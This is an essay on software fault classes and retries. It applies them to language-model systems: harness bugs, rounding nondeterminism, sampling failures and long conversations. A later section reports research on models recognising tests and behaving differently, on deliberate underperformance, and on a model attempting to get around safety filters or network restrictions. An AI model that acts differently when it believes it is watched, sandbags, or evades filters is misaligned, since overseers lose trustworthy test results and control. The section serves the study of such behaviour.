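A single fault can cause one failure or thousands. Suppose a program has eight Bohrbugs and two Mandelbugs. Each Bohrbug causes one failure a year, because users learn to avoid the input that triggers it or install a correction. Each Mandelbug causes one failure a week, because nobody knows what to avoid. That makes 8 + 104 = 112 failures a year. If a retry cures every Mandelbug failure, it cures 93 per cent of the total, even though 80 per cent of the faults are Bohrbugs. An operator considering retries needs the share of failures, while a developer planning tests needs the share of faults.

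Users are not always quick to avoid Bohrbugs. The 153 confirmed reports that Lee and Iyer studied came from only 100 faults, and in 110 of them the fault had already been reported. Corrections took time to write, and users who had not yet had trouble with a fault often put off installing them for fear of causing new problems. Gray had reached a similar conclusion about customers' reasoning. He also cited a finding that most bugs are very unlikely to recur, which is compatible with Lee and Iyer's figures if a small number of faults cause most of the repeats.

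The way reports reach researchers also biases both kinds of study. A customer whose system recovered by itself has little reason to complain, so customer reports understate how often recovery works. A user who can't make a failure happen again may not bother to report it, so bug archives understate the number of Mandelbugs. In the TensorFlow study, Du and colleagues excluded 307 reports because they contained too little information, were out of date or lay outside the project. If half of these had been Mandelbugs, the share would rise from 16 to 28 per cent. The study also covered only closed reports. Developers took a median of 69 days to close a Mandelbug and 34 to close a Bohrbug, so a larger share of Mandelbugs than of Bohrbugs would still have been open when the study ended.

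Gray listed a lack of storage among the conditions that a retry is likely to get past, but the count of faults in Apache, GNOME and MySQL treats a full disc as a condition that persists, because most systems don't free up space by themselves. The same count includes a memory leak in Apache that let a block of shared memory grow beyond 100 megabytes in under five hours. It treats the leak as independent of the environment, because a recovery mechanism that restores everything the program had in memory also restores the leaked memory. But under Grottke and Trivedi's definitions the leak is an aging-related bug, and therefore a Mandelbug.

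Two studies of MySQL illustrate how much the definitions can matter. In the count from the 1990s, only 6 of its 44 serious faults (14 per cent) depended on the environment at all. In the later study that Du and colleagues cite, 38 per cent were Mandelbugs. The studies examined different versions and selected their faults differently, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference, but neither number is a property of MySQL itself.

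The share of Mandelbugs is not the success rate of a retry, because some Mandelbugs recur every time in the same environment. Du and colleagues count a TensorFlow bug that occurs only on Apple's computers as a Mandelbug, since it depends on the surrounding system, but retrying on the same Mac will produce the same failure. An immediate retry would plausibly get past the 32 timing bugs, which are 3 per cent of the 953 bugs, and perhaps a few others. Restarting the program would usually also clear the effects of the 88 aging-related bugs, for a total of about 13 per cent. Moving the work to another type of machine would cure some more. In *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance*, Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez (2024) argue that a new or modified environment can often deal with failures from Mandelbugs, which is a broader claim than saying a plain retry can.

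The last difference is how well tested the software was. Tandem sold its machines to customers who needed them to run for years without stopping, and it presumably removed more of the easy faults than a volunteer project would. Gray's argument implies that the share of Heisenbugs should grow as software matures, because Bohrbugs are easier to find and remove. The evidence for this is weak:

- In Apache, the share of faults that did not depend on the environment stayed about the same from one release to the next.
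- In Chillarege's product, the share of Mandelbugs seemed to fall as the product aged.
- In TensorFlow, the share of Mandelbugs rose for two years and then fell for two. Du and colleagues connect the rise with support for distributed computing and more platforms, and the fall with the new functions that followed the first official release.

This is probably because programmers keep changing the code. Testing filters out Bohrbugs only from code that has been there for a while, and each new function adds more. Gray's hypothesis may therefore hold for a component that has gone unchanged for years but fail for one that changes every month.

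### The Bohrbugs that remain

Even if Gray was right about the proportions, the few Bohrbugs can cause most of the downtime. Lee and Iyer report that a backup usually took about 10 seconds to recover. Gray's timeline for a conventional system that has to restart completely runs to 90 minutes, mostly spent reconnecting the terminals and waiting for users to return to work. Suppose a system has 132 failures, of which a retry cures 131 in 10 seconds each, and the remaining one is a Bohrbug that forces a complete restart. The 131 cures take about 22 minutes in total and the restart takes 90, so less than 1 per cent of the failures cause about 80 per cent of the downtime.

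Yi-Min Wang and colleagues made this argument about network outages in 1997. Retries are still useful, because without them all 132 failures would need a restart, and the system would be down for 198 hours instead of less than two. But once retries are in place, improving them brings little. A takeover ten times as fast would save 20 minutes, whereas correcting the Bohrbug would save 90.

Let b be the share of failures that a retry doesn't cure, r the time a retry takes and R the time a complete restart takes. The average downtime per failure is (1 − b)r + bR. When r is very small, this is close to bR, so retries cut downtime by a factor of at most about 1/b. That limit is 132 for Gray's spooler, but only between 5 and 6 for Tandem's operating system, which did not survive 18 per cent of reported failures. The field studies disagree most about b.

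The formula also assumes that a restart cures failures that a retry does not, which may be too optimistic for a Bohrbug. If a customer's request crashes the program and the customer sends it again after the restart, the program will crash again, and the outage will last until somebody blocks the request or corrects the code.

### What the figures mean for learned components

None of these researchers examined wrong answers from a trained model. The TensorFlow study comes closest, but it covers the code that people use to build and run models. A model can label a photograph of a dog as a cat even when all of that code works correctly. The finding that 78 per cent of TensorFlow faults are Bohrbugs therefore can't be used to estimate what share of a model's wrong answers would persist on a second attempt. The figures do apply to the ordinary software around a model, such as the programs that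 queue requests and manage memory.

A fault's class also leaves out the number that matters most for a retry, the chance that the retry fails. A race condition that causes a failure once in a million runs is a Mandelbug, and so is one that causes a failure in one run out of three. If the attempts are independent, a retry fails once in a million times in the first case and once in three in the second. A modeller therefore can't set a component's retry credit from the share of Mandelbugs among its known faults. The modeller needs p(x), the chance that a fresh attempt on input x fails, and how p(x) varies across inputs.

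The Tandem figures also cover only failures that the system detected, in which a process or processor stopped and its backup took over. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examined 55 serious software incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in spacecraft, rockets and aircraft. In 85 per cent of these, the software produced wrong output rather than stopping. Prokop's team considered whether a reboot would have cleared the problem in each incident, and concluded that rebooting was ineffective against wrong output and unreliable even when the software had gone silent.

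These results do not give a failure rate for reboots. The team selected incidents that had caused deaths, lost missions, other serious losses or close calls, so a failure that a reboot quietly fixed would not be on the list. The judgements were also subjective. But the distinction between stopping and giving a wrong answer matters for learned components. An image classifier normally returns some label, and a language model some text, whether or not it is correct. If nothing detects the mistake, nobody retries, and the success rate of retries after a crash is irrelevant.

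Lee and Iyer's method is more useful here than their percentages. When a system carried on after a failure, they checked whether anything had repeated the failed task and whether the same fault had struck again. An operator of a language model who skips these checks could overestimate how often retries work. If users who get a bad answer give up or ask something else, the logs will show few repeated failures, just as Tandem's backups kept running when nobody reissued the command that had failed.

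## Is a failure caused by sampling in a language model a Heisenbug?

Suppose the bank adds an assistant that uses a language model. A customer types "move 50 from savings to my current account", and the assistant replies that it can't find a savings account. The customer sends the same message again, and the transfer goes through. By Gray's test this was a Heisenbug, but the failure could have started in any of three places:

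- The ordinary code around the model mishandled a reply that was perfectly good.
- The server rounded a number differently because it was busy, and this changed a word in the reply.
- The sampling routine drew an unlucky token.

Developers often can't tell which of these happened. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the problem with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the program. Published studies of such systems sort failures by symptom and cause, not by whether they recur, so the classification below is an argument from the definitions.

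### Faults in the code around the model

An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions as well as write text. Its ordinary code, called the harness, sends the model instructions, reads the reply, runs any tool calls in it and sends back the results. Developers often build harnesses from ready-made frameworks.

Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, examined 409 fixed bugs from five frameworks. General programming mistakes made up 52 per cent of them, most often a case the code did not handle. Only 6 of the 409, or 1.5 per cent, were concurrency faults, the group that includes Gray's race conditions. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, found nearly the same share, 1.4 per cent, in a sample of 385 faults from 40 projects. The most common causes in that sample were mismatched data formats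 between components (28 per cent) and changes in third-party libraries (22 per cent).

Neither team used Grottke and Trivedi's classes, but most of these causes look like Bohrbugs. A library that stops accepting a parameter, for example, will reject it every time. The true share of intermittent faults is probably higher than these figures suggest, because Zhang and colleagues kept only bugs with a confirmed fix, and Shah and colleagues treated reports that nobody could reproduce as noise, although many Mandelbugs are among such reports.

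Some harness faults cause a failure only when the model's reply takes a particular form. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, found 255 of these among 3,037 well-discussed bug reports for four agent projects, or 8.4 per cent. In one, a model put backticks around some words in a short description of a code change. The harness passed the description to the command line, which treats text between backticks as a command, and those words vanished. The description was valid, and a differently worded one would have gone through.

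Whether this bug is a Bohrbug or a Mandelbug depends on what the observer can see. A developer who has recorded the reply can feed it to the harness again and get the same failure every time, so it is a Bohrbug. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of recording for that reason. For a user who sees only the request and the result, it is a Mandelbug, because the failure depends on the wording of the reply, which is generated inside the system and changes between runs. A retry may well work, but correcting the harness prevents the failure for every future reply that contains backticks.

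A retry can also fail because earlier attempts influence it. In 33 of the 255 cases, the agent kept repeating the same or an equivalent action. One agent tried to replace a passage that did not exist in the file, reread the file, and tried the same kind of edit until it reached its limit. The model's input for each retry included a record of the earlier attempts, so p(x) for the original request does not give the chance that the retry fails.

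Users and developers often disagree about which part is at fault. In 168 of the 255 cases, users blamed the harness at least in part or wrote a correction for it. Developers accepted a correction to the harness in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39, and in the rest they took no clear position or did not respond. One user complained that OpenAI's Codex had overwritten edits without asking, and proposed that the harness check the file's version first. A developer answered that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". If the developer is right, there is no faulty line of harness code to find, and the failure should be attributed to the model's sampled output.

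### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

At a temperature of 0 the sampling routine always takes the top-scoring token, so the same request should always produce the same text, but on a shared server it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the best-known test. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

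The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230. The same thing happens with the other 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

A model's scores come from long sums, and the server's chip divides the work among many cores. To save time, the server also processes several users' requests together in a batch. Each core can take a complete sum when the batch is large, but a small batch has fewer sums than cores, so the chip may split a sum between cores and then add the partial totals. The number of people using the server therefore affects the order of the additions, and with it the rounding and the last digits of each score.

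This rarely matters when one token is well ahead, but it can change the output when two are close. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run of the same request, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. The two runs continued with different words, after which the texts could drift further apart.

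Researchers disagree about why the order of the additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that nothing depends on which core finishes first when a language model runs normally, and its researchers got identical results when they repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a chip. They then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions that split a sum the same way whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 generated texts were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size change the order. Yuan and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, because they varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size rather than thread timing.

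The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, adopted the correction. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that in 50 trials of each test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different texts and the new mode always produced one, but the new mode was about 34 per cent slower on average. The new mode also doesn't guarantee the same text on different types of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes to achieve that by using only a standard operation that all the chips round the same way.

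A different text is not necessarily a failure. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are right, because Queens is part of New York City. Yuan and colleagues measured wrong answers by giving a small reasoning model 30 competition maths problems at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, which keeps between two and three significant digits, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy was about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. In a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, it was zero, so the model got the same score on every combination, though not necessarily a higher one than in the 16-bit format.

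These failures fit the definition of a Mandelbug closely. Grottke and Trivedi's system-internal environment includes whatever else the computer is doing, which here means other customers' requests. Thinking Machines Lab similarly says that, for any one user, the other users are a nondeterministic property of the system rather than an input. The time lag in the definition is often present too, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a wrong answer thousands of tokens later. As with the lost deposit, a tester on a quiet server may never see the failure. A retry helps only if the load has changed, and a second later it may not have changed much.

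The fault depends on what the operator promised. If the operator promised the same text for the same request, the fault is the arithmetic that varies with the batch, and the new routines correct it. If the operator promised a right answer, the new routines may only make a near tie always go the same way, which could be the wrong one.

### A Heisenbug by design

Sampling at a temperature above 0 is deliberately random. Designers want the same request to be able to produce different texts, and some training methods need varied attempts to learn from. A retry normally uses a new seed, so it can succeed where the last attempt failed.

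In one respect, retrying suits sampling failures better than it suited Gray's own examples. His process pairs relied on the timing or free storage happening to be different the second time, whereas a new seed makes the second execution different every time. An online note, *LLM debugging starts with retry-versus-rewrite triage*, therefore advises developers to retry if the model produced an unlucky sample from a sound reading of the prompt, and to rewrite the prompt if the model consistently misreads it.

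A failure caused by sampling is a Heisenbug in Gray's sense only if a retry usually works, so p(x), the probability that request x fails, must be low. If p(x) is 0.95, a retry fails 95 per cent of the time, even though the routine draws tokens just as randomly as it does when p(x) is 0.05. Gray's argument from testing gives no reason to expect a low p(x) for a request that nobody has tried before.

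The label also fits Grottke and Trivedi's original wording badly. They require the activation of a fault or the propagation of its errors to be complex, and drawing one token is simple: the routine compares a random number with a threshold. Their later criterion, which includes indirect factors inside the system, fits better as long as the server chooses the seed and the user never sees it. (Lindsay's sense of the word is a separate matter.)

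### A Bohrbug once the seed is an input

The opposite view is that nothing in the computer is random, because anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draws. SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request. It uses the seed to compute a random-looking number for each candidate token, adds that number to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The numbers are distributed so that each token is picked with its assigned probability. LMSYS reports that the same input and seed always give the same token, even at temperatures above 0.

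On this view, a wrong answer is a Bohrbug because it occurs consistently under well-defined conditions: the model, the text, the temperature, the seed and the arithmetic. It is still a Bohrbug if the user doesn't know those conditions.

In practice, those conditions often aren't met. According to tianpan.co's *The Bug You Can't Reproduce Because the Model Picked a Different Token* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, developers need to log all the sampling settings, the exact versions of the model and its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and any documents the system retrieved for the request. The post also warns that fixing the seed alone doesn't guarantee the same output. One reason, given by Yuan and colleagues, is that a change in the order of computation can still alter the sequence of random numbers.

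If every condition that someone could in theory supply counts as an input, the lost deposit is a Bohrbug too, and hardly any Mandelbugs are left. A more useful test is whether anyone actually controls the condition. A server can store a seed as a single number and reuse it, but few systems record the exact order in which their processes ran.

An operator might fix the seed to make debugging easier and forget to change it for retries. If the arithmetic is also reproducible, the retry repeats the failure exactly, just as the two processors in Gray's lockstep pair fail together. Such a retry does not improve reliability, even if p(x) is only 0.05.

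Reproducing the failure is also less useful than for an ordinary Bohrbug. A replay shows a developer which token went wrong, but not which of the model's billions of parameters to change. Blocking the seed doesn't help either, because if the probability of failure p(x) is 0.4, about 40 per cent of all seeds produce a failure.

### No defect, only a failure rate

The remaining position is that a sampling failure is neither kind of bug because there is no bug. The model computed token probabilities with its trained weights, the sampling routine correctly drew a token according to those probabilities, and no line of code is wrong.

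At any temperature T above 0, a token with score s has the weight exp(s/T), which is always greater than zero, so a wrong token always has some chance of being sampled unless the routine excludes unlikely tokens. If any chance of a wrong answer counted as a fault, nearly every request would have one, and the term would no longer be useful. tianpan.co's *Bug Bashes for AI Features* (2026) therefore advises teams that test such products to stop hunting for defects and instead map where the product fails, how often and for which users. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish software defects from "task-level failures", in which the agent fails although its code works as intended.

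This view is persuasive when failures are rare and scattered, but less so when one request fails repeatedly. Suppose the assistant answers a particular question wrongly under every seed. The failure recurs consistently under a well-defined condition, the question itself, so it meets the definition of a Bohrbug even if nobody counts the seed as an input. People can also act on its cause, because retraining the model or rewriting the prompt can change p(x). A fault need not be confined to a single line. By Skeel's account, the Patriot's fault consisted of missing calls in several parts of the program.

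### One token at different temperatures

A small example shows what the randomness does and doesn't cause. Suppose the assistant must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a customer qualifies for the higher interest rate, and no other token is possible. At a temperature of 1, the model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.4 for Anna's request and 0.6 for Ben's. The formula for the probabilities gives the chance of a wrong answer at other temperatures:

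| Temperature | Anna's request | Ben's request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

At a temperature of 1, Anna's and Ben's requests both fail some of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness makes Anna's request always succeed and Ben's always fail.

If the bank receives equal numbers of both kinds of request, the average failure rate is 50 per cent at every temperature in the table, so a test that reports only the average would show no change. But a second attempt can help either customer at a temperature of 1 and neither at 0.

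Operators still have good reason to lower the temperature, because doing so helps wherever the right token has the highest score. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, the right token has a probability of 99 per cent each time, and any wrong token makes the answer wrong. At a temperature of 1 the answer is right only 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and at 0 it is always right.

The terms fault, error and failure explain the difference between Anna and Ben. For Ben, the error is the internal state in which the wrong token has a probability of 0.6. The model produces that state every time it processes the request, apart from tiny rounding differences. Sampling only determines whether this error becomes a failure. In Gray's race condition, by contrast, the error itself appears only when the timing is unlucky. Ben's failure therefore resembles a Bohrbug in its activation, and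 only the propagation of the error is random. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the propagation certain but does not remove the error.

Anna's result at temperature 0 would be less reliable if the wrong token's probability were 0.4999. The two tokens would be almost tied, and on a shared server the rounding could change which one the model picks. At temperature 1, the same rounding would hardly matter, because moving the probability from 0.4999 to 0.5001 would change the chance of failure by only 0.02 percentage points.

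Yuan and colleagues believe that rounding also matters for sampled answers, but their result is not evidence that rounding changes p(x). They tested models on the same 30 maths problems, with 16 sampled attempts at each, and average accuracy varied across hardware settings with a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points. If the 480 attempts are independent, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points.

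### Which label holds where

The three labels are compatible because they apply to systems with different boundaries:

| System | What stays the same on a repeat | Class of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harness alone | the model's reply | Bohrbug, if the harness mishandles that reply |
| Model and sampling routine, with reproducible arithmetic | request, settings and seed | Bohrbug |
| Shared server at temperature 0 | request and settings | Bohrbug if the wrong token leads clearly, Mandelbug if it is nearly tied with the right one |
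| Service that uses a new seed for each attempt | request and settings | Heisenbug in Gray's sense if p(x) is low, in effect a Bohrbug if p(x) is close to 1 |
| Learned function alone | the text so far | neither, because it produces probabilities and not yet an answer |

Customers and programs that resend requests usually get a new seed for each attempt. If the probability p(x) of failure on input x is low, a retry will probably succeed, so in that sense the failure is a Heisenbug for them. An engineer who has the seed and reproducible arithmetic can treat the same failure as a Bohrbug.

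### Why p(x) tells a modeller more

The labels are as coarse for sampling failures as they are for race conditions. By Gray's test, a request with a failure probability p(x) of 0.01 and one with 0.45 are both Heisenbugs. Any dividing line between the classes would also be arbitrary, because a request at 0.49 and one at 0.51 behave almost identically.

Developers can also estimate p(x) without knowing the cause of a failure. They send the request many times, each time with a new seed and without the earlier attempts in the text. If all of 20 attempts fail, p(x) is probably above 0.86, because 20 straight failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time at any lower value. If none of the 20 fails, p(x) is probably below 0.14. Twenty attempts are enough to distinguish an unlucky draw from a persistent failure, but far too few to show that a failure is rare.

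An estimate of p(x) holds only under the conditions that produced it. Ben's p(x) rises from 0.6 to 1 when the operator changes the temperature, although the model and the question stay the same. A new version of the model or a different set of retrieved documents can also change p(x).

The value of p(x) doesn't show where to make a correction. A value of 0.4 could mean that the harness mishandles 40 per cent of the model's replies, that rounding makes the model choose the wrong token in a near tie under 40 per cent of server loads, or that the wrong token simply has a probability of 0.4. Developers can distinguish these causes with replays. They first feed the recorded reply to the harness again, and if a good reply still leads to a failure, the harness is at fault. If the reply was wrong, they repeat the request at temperature 0 with different batch sizes, and an answer that switches between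 right and wrong points to rounding. If the answer stays the same, they repeat the request with new seeds at the normal temperature to estimate p(x) for the learned function. Only a change to the model, the prompt or the sampling settings will alter that probability.

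## Do language models have failures that depend on being observed or on running for a long time?

An estimate of p(x) from repeated trials carries over to real use only if the trials don't change how often the model fails. Two branches of Grottke and Trivedi's scheme cover bugs that could break this condition. The failures of Heisenbugs, in Lindsay's sense, change when someone investigates them, and those of aging-related bugs become more likely the longer a system runs. Language models have something similar to each, though the causes differ from those in ordinary programs.

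### Can a model tell a test from real use?

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

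For the 12 models, the chance that a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real exchange ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Part of the signal is writing style. All the models rated real sessions with one version of Claude as the least test-like, and which model had produced a session explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

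The tests that developers run before a release can be much easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate instance of the same model. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each kind of test as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The main clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

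GPT-5.2 also mentioned being tested without being asked. This happened in its written reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in tests for deception and cheating, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

If a model doesn't mention a test, that is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied a simple formula to the internal numbers of six open models and could distinguish tests from real conversations in all six. Yet when the models answered 1,000 test questions three times each, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign, and in four of the six models the correlation was no stronger than for a randomly chosen signal.

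### Does recognition change behaviour?

A language model's ability to recognise tests matters to a risk model only if it changes the language model's behaviour. To test this, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became active in artificial-looking scenarios. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, although it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the same model, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its recognising tests.

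Results for later models are similar. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes more cooperation with misuse after the same kind of intervention, but little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. These experiments could understate the effect because they suppress only the signals that researchers have found.

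Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of extreme test scenarios, such as blackmail. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic said that the model's output had often identified the scenarios as tests, and that it did not believe the results represented the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind.

The other approach is to keep the request the same and change the text around it. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models. On average the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. A test that tells models they are being graded therefore understates compliance with plain requests by about 5 percentage points. But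 compliance was slightly lower still when the models were told the situation was real, so the experiment doesn't show that they behave better in tests than in real use.

The effect also varies a lot between models. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording produced a statistically significant change. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent in only 5 of 25 models. Most of the evidence so far suggests that models often recognise tests but change their behaviour only a little, with some large exceptions.

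### How this differs from Lindsay's Heisenbug

The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* calls evaluation awareness alignment's version of the observer effect, which is the idea behind Lindsay's joke about Heisenberg. The analogy holds in one important respect, which is that a failure can occur less often when somebody is looking for it than in ordinary use.

The mechanism is different, though, because measurement hid Lindsay's bug by disturbing the running program, whereas a language model's behaviour changes because of the text it receives. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add optional labels called type hints to its Python code in tests but not in normal use. The model treated any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as a test, so the company's name was enough to change the code it wrote,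 even if nobody was measuring anything.

A server can record a conversation without adding anything to the text the model receives, so an operator can watch real use without changing the failure rate, which Lindsay could not do.

It also means that real users can trigger the behaviour a model shows in tests. Many of the 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.2 identified as tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Futurism quotes Anthropic as saying that refusals based on suspicion of a test are "likely to be rare in deployment".

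Recognizing that it is being tested can also make a model look worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences, or deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities.

The test and the real request are different inputs, and the model can have a different but stable failure rate p(x) on each. Repeating the test with new seeds doesn't remove the clue that lets the model recognize it, so the repeats give a more precise estimate of p(x) for the test, which may differ from p(x) for the real request.

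### How far a risk model can rely on test results

Tests can underestimate a model's failure rate if it fails less often when it recognises them. Let d be the share of test attempts in which the model recognises the test, r its failure rate in those attempts and q its failure rate in the others. The test measures dr + (1 − d)q. In the worst case, r is 0. If d is 0.99 and developers see one failure in 10,000 attempts, q is then one in 100. Running a million attempts would make the measured rate more precise, but it would still be 100 times lower than q. If d is 1, the test gives no information about q.

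That is far more pessimistic than the suppression experiments suggest. It also assumes that a model recognises tests during the task as often as it does when asked, but GPT-5.2 mentioned tests much less often than it could identify them. Still, the calculation shows why the risk model can't treat the number of attempts as the only source of uncertainty, as it could for a failure caused purely by sampling. The modeller also needs an allowance for the difference between test and use, and should reduce that allowance only on evidence about the difference.

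The best evidence is a failure rate from real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in internal use, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. Such a rate includes only the failures that monitoring caught, and it is available only after people have started using the model.

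Williams and colleagues tried to estimate a similar rate before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the forecast rates with those after release. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use, with every rate within a factor of 2.6.

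The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, which better engineering could reduce.

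Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was nearly as good as running the simulation, which was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts matter most in such cases, but a modeller doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

Simulation is unlikely to catch very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Developers still need tests that deliberately provoke such failures, and a model may well recognise these tests.

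### Conversations that go wrong as they get longer

The evidence that language models age comes mostly from conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. The models received either a complete request in one message or a request that was incomplete at first and clarified over several turns. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average in the longer conversations (the paper's overview figure gives 35 per cent). The models' best performance fell somewhat, but most of the loss was in reliability. Once a model went wrong, it usually did not recover.

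The loss looks like aging but may have another cause, because the comparison changes two things at once: the conversation has more turns, and the model has to start work with less information. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to the second change. They argue that the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants, and they report that a method for addressing this significantly reduced the loss in a range of models.

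The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the failure comes from the length of the conversation, starting a new one should help even when the user repeats the same words. If it comes from missing information, the same vague request will fail again in a new conversation, which makes the failure closer to a Bohrbug. An experimenter could separate the two by placing a complete request after a long but harmless conversation and checking whether performance still falls. The average drop of 39 per cent doesn't show which explanation is right, and it shouldn't be used as a rate of decline per turn.

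### Accumulated text and accumulated errors

A language model's parameters do not change during a conversation. With each new message, the harness sends the model the context, which contains the instructions, earlier messages, the model's replies and the results of any tool calls. Unless the harness keeps separate notes, the context is the only record of what has happened. Time alone does not change the context, so a conversation left untouched for a week is in the same state afterwards, whereas the Patriot's clock drifted further every hour the battery was on.

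However, errors can accumulate in the context. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to plan a year of savings, and in its second reply the assistant wrongly assumes that she has a joint account. That assumption is now part of the text the assistant receives for every later reply. The first visible failure comes in the twelfth message, when the assistant recommends a transfer that she isn't allowed to make alone. The failure appears long after the mistake, as with the corrected spelling that set a customer's interest rate to zero.

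Leaked memory is useless, so a restart loses nothing by clearing it. But clearing a language model's context to remove a mistake also removes the record of the customer's income, her goals and everything she has already corrected.

The context is also easier to study than the internal state of an aging server. A developer can save it, send it to the model again with 20 new seeds, and estimate p(x) for that point in the conversation. If 18 of the 20 replies rely on the joint account, a retry in the same conversation is nearly useless. If the developer then puts the same question and the correct facts in a new conversation and only 2 of 20 replies fail, the old context is the problem.

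A service's failure rate can also change over weeks without anything building up in the running system. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. Users also bring different requests at different times of year. Restarting would not help with such changes, and the modeller has to update the estimate with recent data.

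### Restarting a conversation

Restarting a language model with an empty context is the counterpart of software rejuvenation. If a model had a 2 per cent chance per turn of making a mistake from which it never recovered, it would spend an average of 38 per cent of a 50-turn conversation working from a mistake. Starting a fresh context every 10 turns, with a correct account of the task each time, would reduce that share to 10 per cent.

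The benefit of a restart depends on the account being correct in the new context. If the model summarizes the old conversation, the summary may carry over the joint account. It can also omit something the customer said only once, such as the date by which she needs the money, in which case the restart causes a new failure. Gray's systems avoided the first problem by restarting each transaction from the original request. A harness can do something similar by rebuilding the context from the user's own messages and the bank's records.

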